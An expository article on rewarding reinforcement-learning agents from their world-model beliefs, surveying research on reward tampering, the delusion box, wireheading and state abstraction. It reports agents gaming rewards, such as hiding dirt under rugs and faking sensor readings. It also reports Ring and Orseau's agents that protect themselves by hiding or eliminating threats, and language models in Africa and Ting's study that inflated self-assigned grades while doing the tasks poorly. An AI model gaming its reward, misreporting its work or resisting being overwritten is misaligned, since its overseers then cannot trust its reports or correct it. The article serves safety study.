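# Rewarding an agent by the states of its own world model, and how the agent can game that reward

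## What it means to reward an agent's internal state

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, such as from a game's points counter, a sensor, or a person who rates the result. Many recent agents also learn a model of their surroundings, and a designer can compute the reward from the state of that model instead. A household robot would then earn reward when its model represents the floor as clean, whatever its camera currently shows. This removes one reason to fool the camera, because a model with some memory may still represent dirt that the camera no longer shows. But the robot now earns reward for anything that puts its model in a high-scoring state, which may happen while the floor is still dirty.

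### Agents, policies and rewards

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, which changes the environment and leads to a new observation. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that chooses its actions using an internal state. The agent computes this state at each step from the previous internal state, the last action and the new observation. A policy is the rule that maps the internal state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

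The agent maximises the expected total of its rewards over time. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A γ close to 1 makes it worthwhile for the agent to spend many steps preparing, whether to do the job or to game the reward.

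An agent rarely sees everything that matters. The usual formal model of this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) defines a POMDP by its world states, actions, observations and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, the observation function gives the probability of each observation in a given state, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent never receives the state that R depends on. It has only its history, which consists of the observations and actions so far.

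Since the history grows at every step, agents work with a summary of it, the belief state. In the textbook version, this is a probability distribution over world states, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, derives its update in two steps. The agent first applies the transition function to the old distribution to predict which states the world is probably in after the last action. It then reweights each state by how probable the new observation is in that state. The new belief b′(s′) is proportional to O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), where T is the transition function and O the observation function. If a car has filmed a child running behind a parked van, it would still assign a high probability to a child being there when its camera shows only the van.

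This distribution keeps everything in the history that matters for decisions, a well-known result that *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) restates. One can therefore rewrite the problem with beliefs in place of states. The reward for a belief b is then the average of R(s, a) over all states, weighted by their probabilities: Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Rewarding an agent on its beliefs in this sense is an old and respected practice. However, the formula assumes that someone knows the transition and observation probabilities and has written down R for every state of the world.

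### World models and latent states

An agent in a real kitchen starts with neither the probabilities nor the list of states, so it has to learn a substitute, called a world model. This model predicts what the agent will observe, or what state it will be in, after each action. Zhu notes that people also use the term more loosely, for video generators and learned simulators of many kinds, including some that ignore actions.

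Predicting every pixel of the next camera image takes a lot of computation and is mostly pointless. Many world models therefore start with an encoder, the part of the agent that turns observations into an internal state, and make their predictions about that state. This latent state is a compressed description of the situation, usually a list of numbers. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a latent state to cover aspects of the world beyond the current observation, to change over time in a way that helps predict what comes next, and to reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. A latent state that depends on the whole history is also a belief state, in the broad sense of a summary that the agent uses to predict, even if nobody can read probabilities from it.

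Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, built an agent of this kind that is still a useful example because its parts are cleanly separate. The task was a car-racing game seen from above. They first recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random. On those recordings they trained an encoder, which compresses each video frame into a short vector and learns by trying to rebuild the frame from that vector. Next they trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to give a probability distribution for the next vector after each action. Neither part had any information about the reward. They then used the game's reward to train a tiny controller, with 867 parameters, that turned the current vector and the network's memory into steering, acceleration and braking. The controller averaged 632 points with the frame's vector alone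 and 906 with the memory added, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The memory evidently supplied information that driving requires and a single frame lacks.

In that experiment the actions depended on the internal state, but the reward still came from the game. Later designs also compute the reward from the internal state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common structure, the recurrent state-space model, whose internal state has a memory part h and a random part z. The model predicts both the observation and the reward from h and z together, so reading a reward off an internal state becomes routine. At first this reward is only a forecast of what the environment will deliver, and it can be checked against the actual reward. But when the policy trains on imagined sequences inside the world model, the environment delivers no reward. As Zhu explains, the reward then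 has to come from a learned predictor or some other evaluator, and the policy optimises whatever that evaluator returns.

Zhu also warns against confusing the latent state with the world state. The world state belongs to the environment and follows its laws. The agent constructs the latent state, which need not match the world state one-to-one. For example, two different situations in the world may produce the same latent state. In a textbook belief state, each entry is the probability of a state that somebody has defined. The numbers in a learned latent state have no such labels, so a designer who wants to reward "the floor is clean" has to find out whether and where the numbers encode that fact.

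### Where a reward can be read

The pieces form a chain:

world state → observation → internal state → reward

A reward could in principle depend directly on the world, on the agent's sensor readings, or on its internal state. The intended outcome is the condition the designer wants in the world. An observation-based reward is computed from sensor readings. A belief-based reward is computed from the agent's belief state or latent state, using a function called the reward mapping.

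No machine can observe the world directly, so the formal model in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives neither the agent nor the reward function full access to the state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why this matters in practice. First, many tasks require bringing the outside world into some condition, which an agent can confirm only through imperfect perception. Second, something physical has to compute the reward, however abstract it is, and a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with that sensor or set of transistors.

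In a game or simulator, a programmer can write a reward that uses the full state, because the code contains it. But this gives access only to the simulated state. A variable for dirt in a simulated kitchen doesn't measure the dirt in a real one. Having a person assign the reward doesn't give access to the real state either, because the person's rating is also based on observations. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

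The designer can still base the reward on the agent's sensors or on its internal state. Using the internal state adds no information because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. A reward function with access to every past observation and action could do at least as well. Amodei and colleagues note that some such function is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it. The belief state offers a summary of the history, which the agent already maintains for its own planning. The designer therefore depends on the quality of a summary that the agent made for a different purpose.

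### A robot, a rug and four faults

A hypothetical house-cleaning robot has a camera and can either remove dirt or push it under a rug, which is quicker. Its encoder reduces everything the robot has seen and done to a latent state that records only whether dirt is visible, and its reward mapping gives a high reward when that state records no visible dirt. The designer wants a house without dirt. If the robot pushes the dirt under the rug, its latent state accurately records no visible dirt and the robot gets a high reward, but the dirt is still in the house.

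Similar robots appear in the literature. Amodei and colleagues used a fictional office cleaner that might cover messes with something it could not see through, or shut its eyes. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a working version on one small fixed grid, where a simulated robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The robot was trained on a reward that counted cells without visible dirt, and it learned to conceal dirt and delivered none to the bin. Unlike the invented robot, Osei's agent received an input that marked covered dirt and bare floor differently, so it had the information to tell them apart, although its reward counted both as free of visible dirt.

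Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a familiar case, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the term to current language models and counts an action as gaming if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it.

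At least four different faults can lead an agent to game a belief-based reward. Distinguishing them is useful because they need different repairs.

The robot might deceive its sensors, for example by holding a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera. Everitt and colleagues call this reward-input tampering, which means that the agent changes how the information reaching the reward function relates to the facts it is meant to represent. Some change in that relation is expected, as when a robot turns its head, and it counts as tampering only when it goes beyond the range the designer intended. Their examples include a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived and, at the extreme, the "delusion box", an imagined device that gives an agent complete control over what the reward function receives. Belief-based rewards are mainly meant to address this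 problem. If the robot's state still represents the dirt behind the picture, the robot gets no reward for holding the picture up.

The compressed state can omit information that matters. The invented robot had all the evidence it needed, since it had watched the dirt go under the rug, but its encoder discarded that evidence. Hiding the dirt could also count as tricking the camera under a definition that compares observations with the relevant facts. If two situations produce the same latent state, every reward mapping on that state gives them the same reward, however carefully the designer builds it. Training for accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a better state. Zhu gives the limiting case of an encoder that returns the same constant for every history, which makes its next state perfectly predictable but useless for any decision. Everitt and colleagues remark that training a model to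 predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. In a less extreme case than Zhu's, a house where nobody ever lifts the rug, prediction alone therefore doesn't encourage the model to keep track of what lies beneath.

Suppose the robot now gets a better encoder, with separate entries for visible dirt and for dirt under the rug. The reward mapping can still assign the wrong reward to a state. If the designer fitted the mapping to examples in which no dirt was ever under the rug, it may ignore that entry and give full reward to a house with a filthy rug. Everitt and colleagues warn more generally that an agent may game its reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. In this example, the robot's internal state still contains the information about the rug, so a better mapping would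 be enough to fix the error.

Finally, the model can predict wrongly. An agent that plans with a world model compares the futures the model predicts, and it tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates. For example, the robot's model might predict that dirt vanishes when the robot drives over it at full speed. Model exploitation means choosing a policy because the world model wrongly predicts that it will do well. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in a second experiment, in which the agent trained inside a learned imitation of a shooting game and found ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from firing. Fresh observations can expose wrong predictions more readily than they can expose lost information. After driving over the dirt, the robot will see that the dirt is still there, provided that it looks and its encoder registers what it sees.

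A good task score does not show whether an agent has any of these faults, or which ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three current designs (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simple simulated control tasks. They gave each world model a recorded series of actions, had it predict the latent states without further observations, and compared these predictions with the latent states that the encoder inferred from the actual observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks even where the predicted and inferred states agreed very poorly.

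To find the source of the errors, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained separate networks to recover physical quantities from the latent states. The networks recovered positions well, with errors mostly between 0 and 7 percent of those from a decoder trained on shuffled data. Velocity errors were larger, at 3 to 22 percent, and were worse for models that worked from images than for models that received the simulator's state directly. The researchers also deliberately introduced faults in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart and plans with the true simulator. When they added noise to the predicted transitions, the score fell, but the physical quantities could still be recovered perfectly. When they added noise to the encoder, the score could stay high even as the predicted and inferred latent states diverged. The study therefore shows that an agent can perform its task well with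 an internal state that would be a poor basis for a reward. It does not show an agent gaming a belief-based reward, because the simulator computed all the rewards from its true state.

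## Choosing whether reward reads the sensors or the agent's beliefs

Sensors are a simpler basis for a reward than the agent's internal state. A camera works from the first day, and people can understand its images without decoding a learned state. The main argument against sensors is that a capable enough agent could control their readings.

### An agent that controls its own observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box, a device that transforms the environment's observations before the agent receives them. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. If the agent writes a program that always outputs a picture of a clean floor, it will see a clean floor whatever happens outside. The box stands for any control an agent might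 gain over its own inputs, and Ring and Orseau thought an intelligent agent would probably find some.

They analysed variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer can run it, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if lack of skill didn't limit it.

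In the reinforcement-learning variant, a reward between 0 and 1 arrives as part of each observation, so the agent can program the box to replace it with a constant 1. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Trying the box yields at least P · 1 on average, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone yields at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, since no world can give more than 1. The box is therefore the better choice once

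P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.8 on average in a world with a box, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At P = 0.9, the box yields at least 0.9 and honest work at most 0.82. This calculation favors honest work because it assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. If honest work earned 0.8 in either world, the agent would switch to the box at P = 0.8. A designer can raise the threshold by raising the reward for honest work, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work earns the maximum.

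The argument requires P to be that high, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be that sure of the box. An agent that has never found a way to control its sensors may do its intended task for a long time, but this is little evidence of what it would do after finding one.

Replacing the reward signal with a test on the observations doesn't help. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. If the box can fake the required observations in three steps and actually reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1 percent. Another variant, which scores by predicting its inputs correctly, programs the box to output something predictable. Only a variant that scores by learning about its environment avoids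 constant use of the box, because the box would cut it off from most of what there is to learn. Few useful tasks consist of learning alone, so this exception rarely helps a designer.

An agent with a box might still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau considered agents whose program the environment can overwrite. Once the box fixes the reward at 1, the reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward only if its program is overwritten, and in a simplified case they argue that it behaves exactly like an agent built to survive. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before using the box, and they suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

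Judging the agent's work more carefully wouldn't remove its incentive to tamper with its reward sensor. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward a judge gives from the reward the agent receives. A chess judge, for example, gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and a "self-delusion function" converts this into the reward the agent receives. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 even after a loss, however good the judge is. Researchers call it "wireheading" when an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing the task, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

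An agent can also interfere with things beyond its own sensors. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses Dewey's parallel argument from 2011 that reinforcement-learning agents will alter their environments to get reward, whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. A robot that earns reward whenever its owner presses a button could take the button and press it itself. Protecting the robot's camera would not prevent this, because the camera would accurately show the button being pressed. As a remedy, Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, which are rules for valuing what happens, and a probability for each that depends on what the agent observes. The agent then learns which utility functions deserve the most weight.

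An agent that has to work out its goal from reward alone can make a mistake that more experience wouldn't correct. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them. According to *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. As long as people send rewards honestly, this explanation and the correct one predict the same rewards. They differ only if the agent interferes, and the reward it then gets fits the mistaken explanation.

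### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard accepted that Ring and Orseau's argument holds for agents whose utility depends only on observations. He proposed that an agent should instead learn a model of its environment and compute its utility from that model. The idea came partly from introspection. While writing, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but from his mental model of them he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. If he watched a film that evening, it would show him false events, but it wouldn't change his beliefs about the real world because he would know it was a film.

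Hibbard's agent first goes through a training period in which a separate utility function rewards it for learning about its environment. From its history h of actions and observations, it looks for the most probable model, which is the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q). Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce h, and ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. The prior is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length, so the agent prefers short explanations.

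After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function. The model has internal states, and a sequence of them, z, is one possible account of what has been going on behind the observations. Hibbard calls this an internal history. The designer's rule u_q(h, z) assigns a utility to each such account. Since the agent can't be sure which one is true, it averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability:

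u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The formula has the same form as the textbook reward for a belief state, but Hibbard's agent discovers the states itself, so the designer has to write the utility function before they exist. Hibbard therefore has the designer write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and assumes a procedure that finds John Smith and his health in the finished model. The specification can include text, images and recordings.

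### Why covering the sensors costs utility

The environment in Hibbard's main example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped. The agent has two sensors, which show s and v, so it never sees r directly. Its utility is 1 when it correctly names the current value of r, and 0 otherwise. It also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both sensor readings with values the agent chooses.

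The agent can discover that there is more to the environment than its two readings. Most of the time, the readings repeat a seven-step cycle, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to record a position in that cycle. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the readings usually resume where the cycle would have been without the interruption, so something outside the readings must have stored the position. Hibbard argues that the shortest model that fits this behavior has three environment variables and the same rules as the real environment. He wrote a program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules, and only the true rules, in two equivalent orderings, reproduced the cycle. He says only that the agent is "very likely" to learn the right model, because coincidences in its data could always suggest another.

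The agent then applies the utility formula using p, the probability its model gives to r being true. Naming "true" earns p on average, and naming "false" earns 1 − p. An agent with no idea about r earns 0.5 per step, and an agent that is certain earns 1. In Hibbard's equations, r equals the value s had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps its sensors uncovered has already seen that value and can be certain of r.

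If the agent turns on the box, its readings contain only what it put there. The model includes the effect of the switch, so these readings don't count as evidence about s or v. The agent must calculate forward from its last genuine observation, with a 1 percent chance at each step of a flip it can't see. The chance of no flip in 50 unobserved steps is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Some flips cancel out or don't affect r at that moment, so the agent would still name r correctly about 78 percent of the time, but this figure keeps falling towards 50 percent. The agent can predict this loss before it touches the switch. If its utility had instead counted the steps on which the first sensor read "true", it could have fixed that reading at "true" and received 1 on every step from then on.

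In a second example, the agent can see the variable it cares about and has to predict its next value. The variable keeps each value for at least four steps, so three predictions out of four are certain and the fourth has a 50% chance of being right, which gives an average utility of 0.875. With the box on, the average falls to 0.5. Hibbard defines the utility by the variable in the environment, so faking the reading gains nothing. If the utility instead counted matches with the sensor reading, the agent could set the reading to whatever it had predicted and score 1 every time.

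Hibbard proves that the agent won't rewrite its utility function to make itself value the box later, provided that its discounting stays constant, the environment can neither read nor change its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent would judge the rewrite by its present utility function, which assigns low utility to a future spent in the box. The proof applies equally to agents with observation-based rewards, so this protection isn't specific to agents that use a model.

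### What the examples leave open

Hibbard says that he argues by example and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids deluding itself. His general reason is that an agent has to sharpen its probabilities to maximise utility, so it has to keep observing. In both examples, though, the agent earns utility by guessing correctly, so ignorance directly lowers its utility. Most tasks do not reward correct guesses in this way. A cleaning robot that earns 1 for a clean floor, and believes with probability 0.7 that the floor is clean, has an expected utility of 0.7. If it looks, it will find a clean floor with probability 0.7 and dirt with probability 0.3, so looking alone leaves its expected utility at 0.7. Looking helps only because the robot can then clean up any dirt it finds. Only Hibbard's point that covering the camera brings no gain carries over to any task, as long as the model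 correctly represents what the cover does. Whether covering the camera also brings a loss depends on what the agent could have done with the information.

Hibbard also notes that further observations have no value if the world is fully predictable and the agent has learned an accurate model of it. The agent then gains nothing from the box, but has no reason to stay out of it either. An agent that wrongly believed its world was fully predictable would be in the same position, and would have no motive to make the observations that could correct that belief.

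The specification also has to match something in the learned model. Hibbard distinguishes environments that the designer knows completely, partly, or not at all. The designer knows chess completely and can write the utility directly in terms of the model. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility is impossible, though Hibbard adds that nobody could write a good function of the observations either. He places the physical world in between. A specification for it may match nothing in the learned model, or several things, and the agent then fails or has to keep learning.

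A reward computed from the agent's beliefs depends on the quality of its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), a short note, concedes this but replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. Hibbard's example is that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that even a model without serious errors is an approximation, because the agent has seen a limited history and has limited computing resources, so any utility computed from the model is also an approximation. The pistol comparison is weak in one respect, because mistaking the pistol is an accident that the agent would want to avoid. An error that makes the model represent a dirty floor as clean raises the agent's utility, so an agent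 that searches for high utility will tend to find it.

### Rewarding the whole history or the belief state

Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard solved the delusion box problem only in specific cases, and they look for conditions that hold for agents of any ability. They ask whether tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent can tamper and would get more reward by doing so. They draw a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. The agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions through that thing to a reward. This method can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

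In one model of reward-input tampering, a variable describes how the relevant facts turn into an observation, and tampering changes that variable. The agent's action can affect this variable, which in turn affects the observation. If the reward depends on the latest observation, the agent may therefore get more reward by tampering.

Their example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in its most recent view of the goal area. A tile outside the goal area adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it, and the fakes move with the agent. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without ever pushing the real diamond. If it tries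 to add a fifth fake, they all disappear and its view returns to normal.

An agent has some reason not to tamper with the observations that determine its reward if it also uses them to find its way around. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the reward function has its own sensor. The agent can fool a separate reward camera without losing any information it needs for planning. Adding an independent camera to check on a robot can thus strengthen the robot's incentive to tamper, if it can reach that camera.

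One solution is to base the reward on the entire history of actions and observations. If a fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task, a reward function exists that gives reward only while the agent has followed that rule. On the grid, it would reward one step up and one step to the right, and then standing still. This proves that a history-based reward can avoid tampering, but Everitt and colleagues admit that the construction has little practical use, because a designer who already knew the right behaviour could program it directly. A useful reward function has to detect a finished task however the agent went about it, using a long record that may include doctored observations.

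The belief state is a shorter input, and Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's suggestion that the reward function should read it. Observations then affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs. On the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can see where the diamond is. Any fakes it adds later can be removed, and the real positions will then determine what it sees. Tracking the real diamond while a fake covers the view therefore helps a model predict future observations, just as keeping count while its box was on helped Hibbard's agent. If the belief state contains the real position, a reward function can read it there and ignore the fakes.

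The agent might then have an incentive to alter the predictive model instead of the camera. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no such incentive if its reward function is fixed, it always evaluates plans with its current model, and it plans as if it would keep that model. They also assume that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Models that continue to learn add further complications.

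### The reward function has to read the beliefs correctly

According to Everitt and colleagues, belief-based rewards prevent reward-input tampering only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent can game the reward through states that the function evaluates incorrectly, as it could when the mapping ignored dirt under the rug.

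The same fault can let an agent raise its reward by tampering with its sensors. Suppose a designer fits the reward mapping to belief states recorded while a cleaning robot's camera was working normally. In those states, certain entries represented dirt, and low values in them corresponded to clean floors. The robot now covers its camera. Its belief state correctly represents the dirt as still there but unseen, but happens to store this in different entries. The original entries hold low values, so the mapping returns a high reward. The robot has gained reward by tampering with its camera, even though the reward depends on its beliefs and those beliefs are correct.

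Everitt and colleagues are fairly optimistic that a reward function can meet the condition. If the agent leaves its predictive model alone, the relation between world states and belief states stays stable, so people could in principle learn to interpret the belief states. They leave the question of whether belief-based or history-based rewards are easier to build to future experiments, and suggest that the best reward functions may use both.

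A belief state can track progress only if observations sometimes reveal it. Everitt and colleagues note that the reward function can encourage the agent to seek such observations by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete. Whether this works depends on how the reward mapping treats uncertainty. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.6 that the floor is clean, and has time for one good look but not for more cleaning. If the mapping returns the probability itself, the robot gets 0.6 without looking and 0.6 on average if it looks. If the mapping gives a reward of 1 for any probability above 0.5, the robot gets 1 without looking but only 0.6 on average if it looks, so it does better not to look. If the mapping gives a reward of 1 only for probabilities above 0.99, the robot gets nothing without looking and 0.6 on average if it looks. The second mapping therefore gives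 the robot a reason to avoid evidence, even though its beliefs are equally accurate in all three cases.

A designer can make belief states easier to read by keeping them small and labelled. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses reward machines to describe tasks. A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages and the events that move the agent between them. If an agent has to bring coffee to an office, the stages are having no coffee yet, having the coffee and having delivered it. The agent's detectors sometimes report events wrongly, so the agent calculates how probable each event is given the detector's output and maintains a belief about which stage it has reached. It uses this belief to give itself extra rewards that guide its learning.

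The method also learns the reward machine from the agent's noisy records. It performed about as well as methods that started with a handwritten machine, and better than a recurrent network that had to summarise the history by itself. Each entry in this belief has a plain meaning, such as "probably has the coffee", so a person can check what the guiding reward responds to. The detectors were unreliable, but the agent wasn't trying to fool them, so the results support using beliefs to cope with noise, which is an easier problem than tampering.

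### When a system grades itself

A belief-based reward depends on the agent's own judgement, so the agent might judge in its own favour. Africa and Ting (2026) tested a version of this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* by training language models whose self-assigned grades set their reward.

They first proved a result that resembles Ring and Orseau's inequality but involves no doubt about whether the box exists. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one manipulating action is always available and always yields 1, and that every honest action yields at most r on average, where r is below 1. Manipulating is then better than any honest action by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. An honest step loses at least 1 − r immediately, and it can't lead to a better future, because manipulating at every step already earns the maximum.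 If the best honest action earns 0.8, the advantage is at least 0.2. A model that grades itself has such a manipulating action, because it can always give itself a 1.

The experiment had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An external score measured the quality of each answer. For the summaries this was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

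Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In Control, the model answered and received the external score as its reward. In Honest, it also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In Selfgrade, its own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them had to come from using the grade as the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was only about 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting calculated grade inflation, which is the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, where the grade had no effect on the reward. More than half of the inflation in Selfgrade therefore appeared without the incentive, and only the remainder can be attributed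 to it. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and zero or less in Honest.

Llama mostly gave up on the tasks once it could set its own reward. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right, so a designer who looked only at its arithmetic might not notice that the reward had stopped measuring accuracy. Africa and Ting acknowledge that two models of this size and three simple tasks may not represent larger systems. They also warn that a model with a better understanding of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if its reward didn't depend on those grades.

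Selfgrade differs from a belief-based reward of Hibbard's kind because its reward also trained the grading. The model output its own grade, and training adjusted the answering and grading together, so it directly reinforced whatever made the model write high numbers. The model needed no evidence to write a 1, and nothing that happened afterwards contradicted the grade. In Hibbard's design, the belief comes from a model that the agent has fitted to its history, and a high utility does not make a model fit better. The agent can change its beliefs only by acting, for example by looking under a rug or covering a camera, and the model accounts for the action when interpreting what the agent sees next. If the agent wrongly believes the floor is clean, the next glimpse of dirt will be evidence against that belief.

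This protection depends on how the system is trained. If the training signal from the reward also adjusts the encoder or the world model, the encoder can learn to produce whatever states the reward mapping scores highly. The belief state then works much like a grade the agent gives itself. Training the encoder and world model without that signal prevents this, but the agent can still choose actions that lead to states the mapping scores incorrectly. The Honest condition does not test this, because the reward there came from the external score and the model could not gain reward by influencing its own assessment.

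## Keeping in the compressed state what the reward needs

No reward mapping can separate situations that the encoder has merged into one latent state, as the example of the robot with the rug showed. A designer therefore has to know which situations an encoder can safely merge, and which ones its training is likely to merge whether or not that is safe.

### When two situations can share a state

An encoder can map two histories to the same latent state without harm if two conditions hold for every action. The first is that the intended reward, averaged over the world states each history leaves possible, is the same for both histories. The second is that each possible next latent state is as probable after one history as after the other.

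If rewards are equal within every merged group, a correct reward mapping exists, because it can return each group's shared value. Equal futures matter because the agent computes each internal state from the previous one. For example, two houses may both have clean floors, but in one the robot's dust bag is torn and will spill on the next trip to the bin. Both houses deserve full reward now, but an internal state that merges them can't predict the spill. If the bag spills behind the robot, out of the camera's view, later internal states will miss that dirt too.

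Researchers call a grouping that meets both conditions a bisimulation. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it for world states, which can share a group only if they have the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group. A bisimulation can still discard a lot of detail, such as the colour of the wallpaper, as long as that detail affects neither the reward nor where the dirt ends up. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set a stricter standard and call a world model "faithful" only if its latent state distinguishes every pair of world states. That suits a model meant for many tasks, but a model used for a single reward doesn't need to distinguish them all.

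An agent can also act well on less than a bisimulation. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five kinds of state abstraction that the same three researchers had defined in 2006. Most of them refer to the value of an action, which is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following some policy. From strictest to loosest, they are:

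| What merged states have in common | Is the best policy for the merged problem also best in the full one? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of the next merged state (bisimulation) | Yes |
| The value of every action, whatever policy follows | Yes |
| The value of every action when the best policy follows | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

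Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world whose state includes a colour. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action has to keep the colour, but one that preserves only the best action and its value can drop it, because changing the colour is never the best action. The looser kinds can thus discard information about how bad the bad actions are, which is a drawback for a reward because it has to score whatever the agent tries.

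All five kinds also depend on a particular reward function. If someone computes the values from a faulty reward, the guarantees in the table apply only to how well the agent earns that reward.

### What approximate merging can cost

In practice, two situations are rarely exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, ask how much an agent can lose if it merges states that are only similar. Suppose that, for every action, the values under the best policy differ by at most ε within each merged group. The agent finds the best policy for the merged problem and follows it in the full one. Compared with the best possible policy, it then loses at most

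2ε / (1 − γ)²

in total discounted reward. The proof builds this up in stages. Merging can make the value of an action wrong by ε/(1 − γ), because an error of up to ε can recur at every discounted step. Choosing an action means comparing two such values, so a single choice can cost 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent chooses at every step, which brings in the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an agent that solves the merged problem exactly. Even then, ε must be very small for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2. An ε of 0.05 limits it to 10, which rules nothing out because no policy can earn more than 10 in total.

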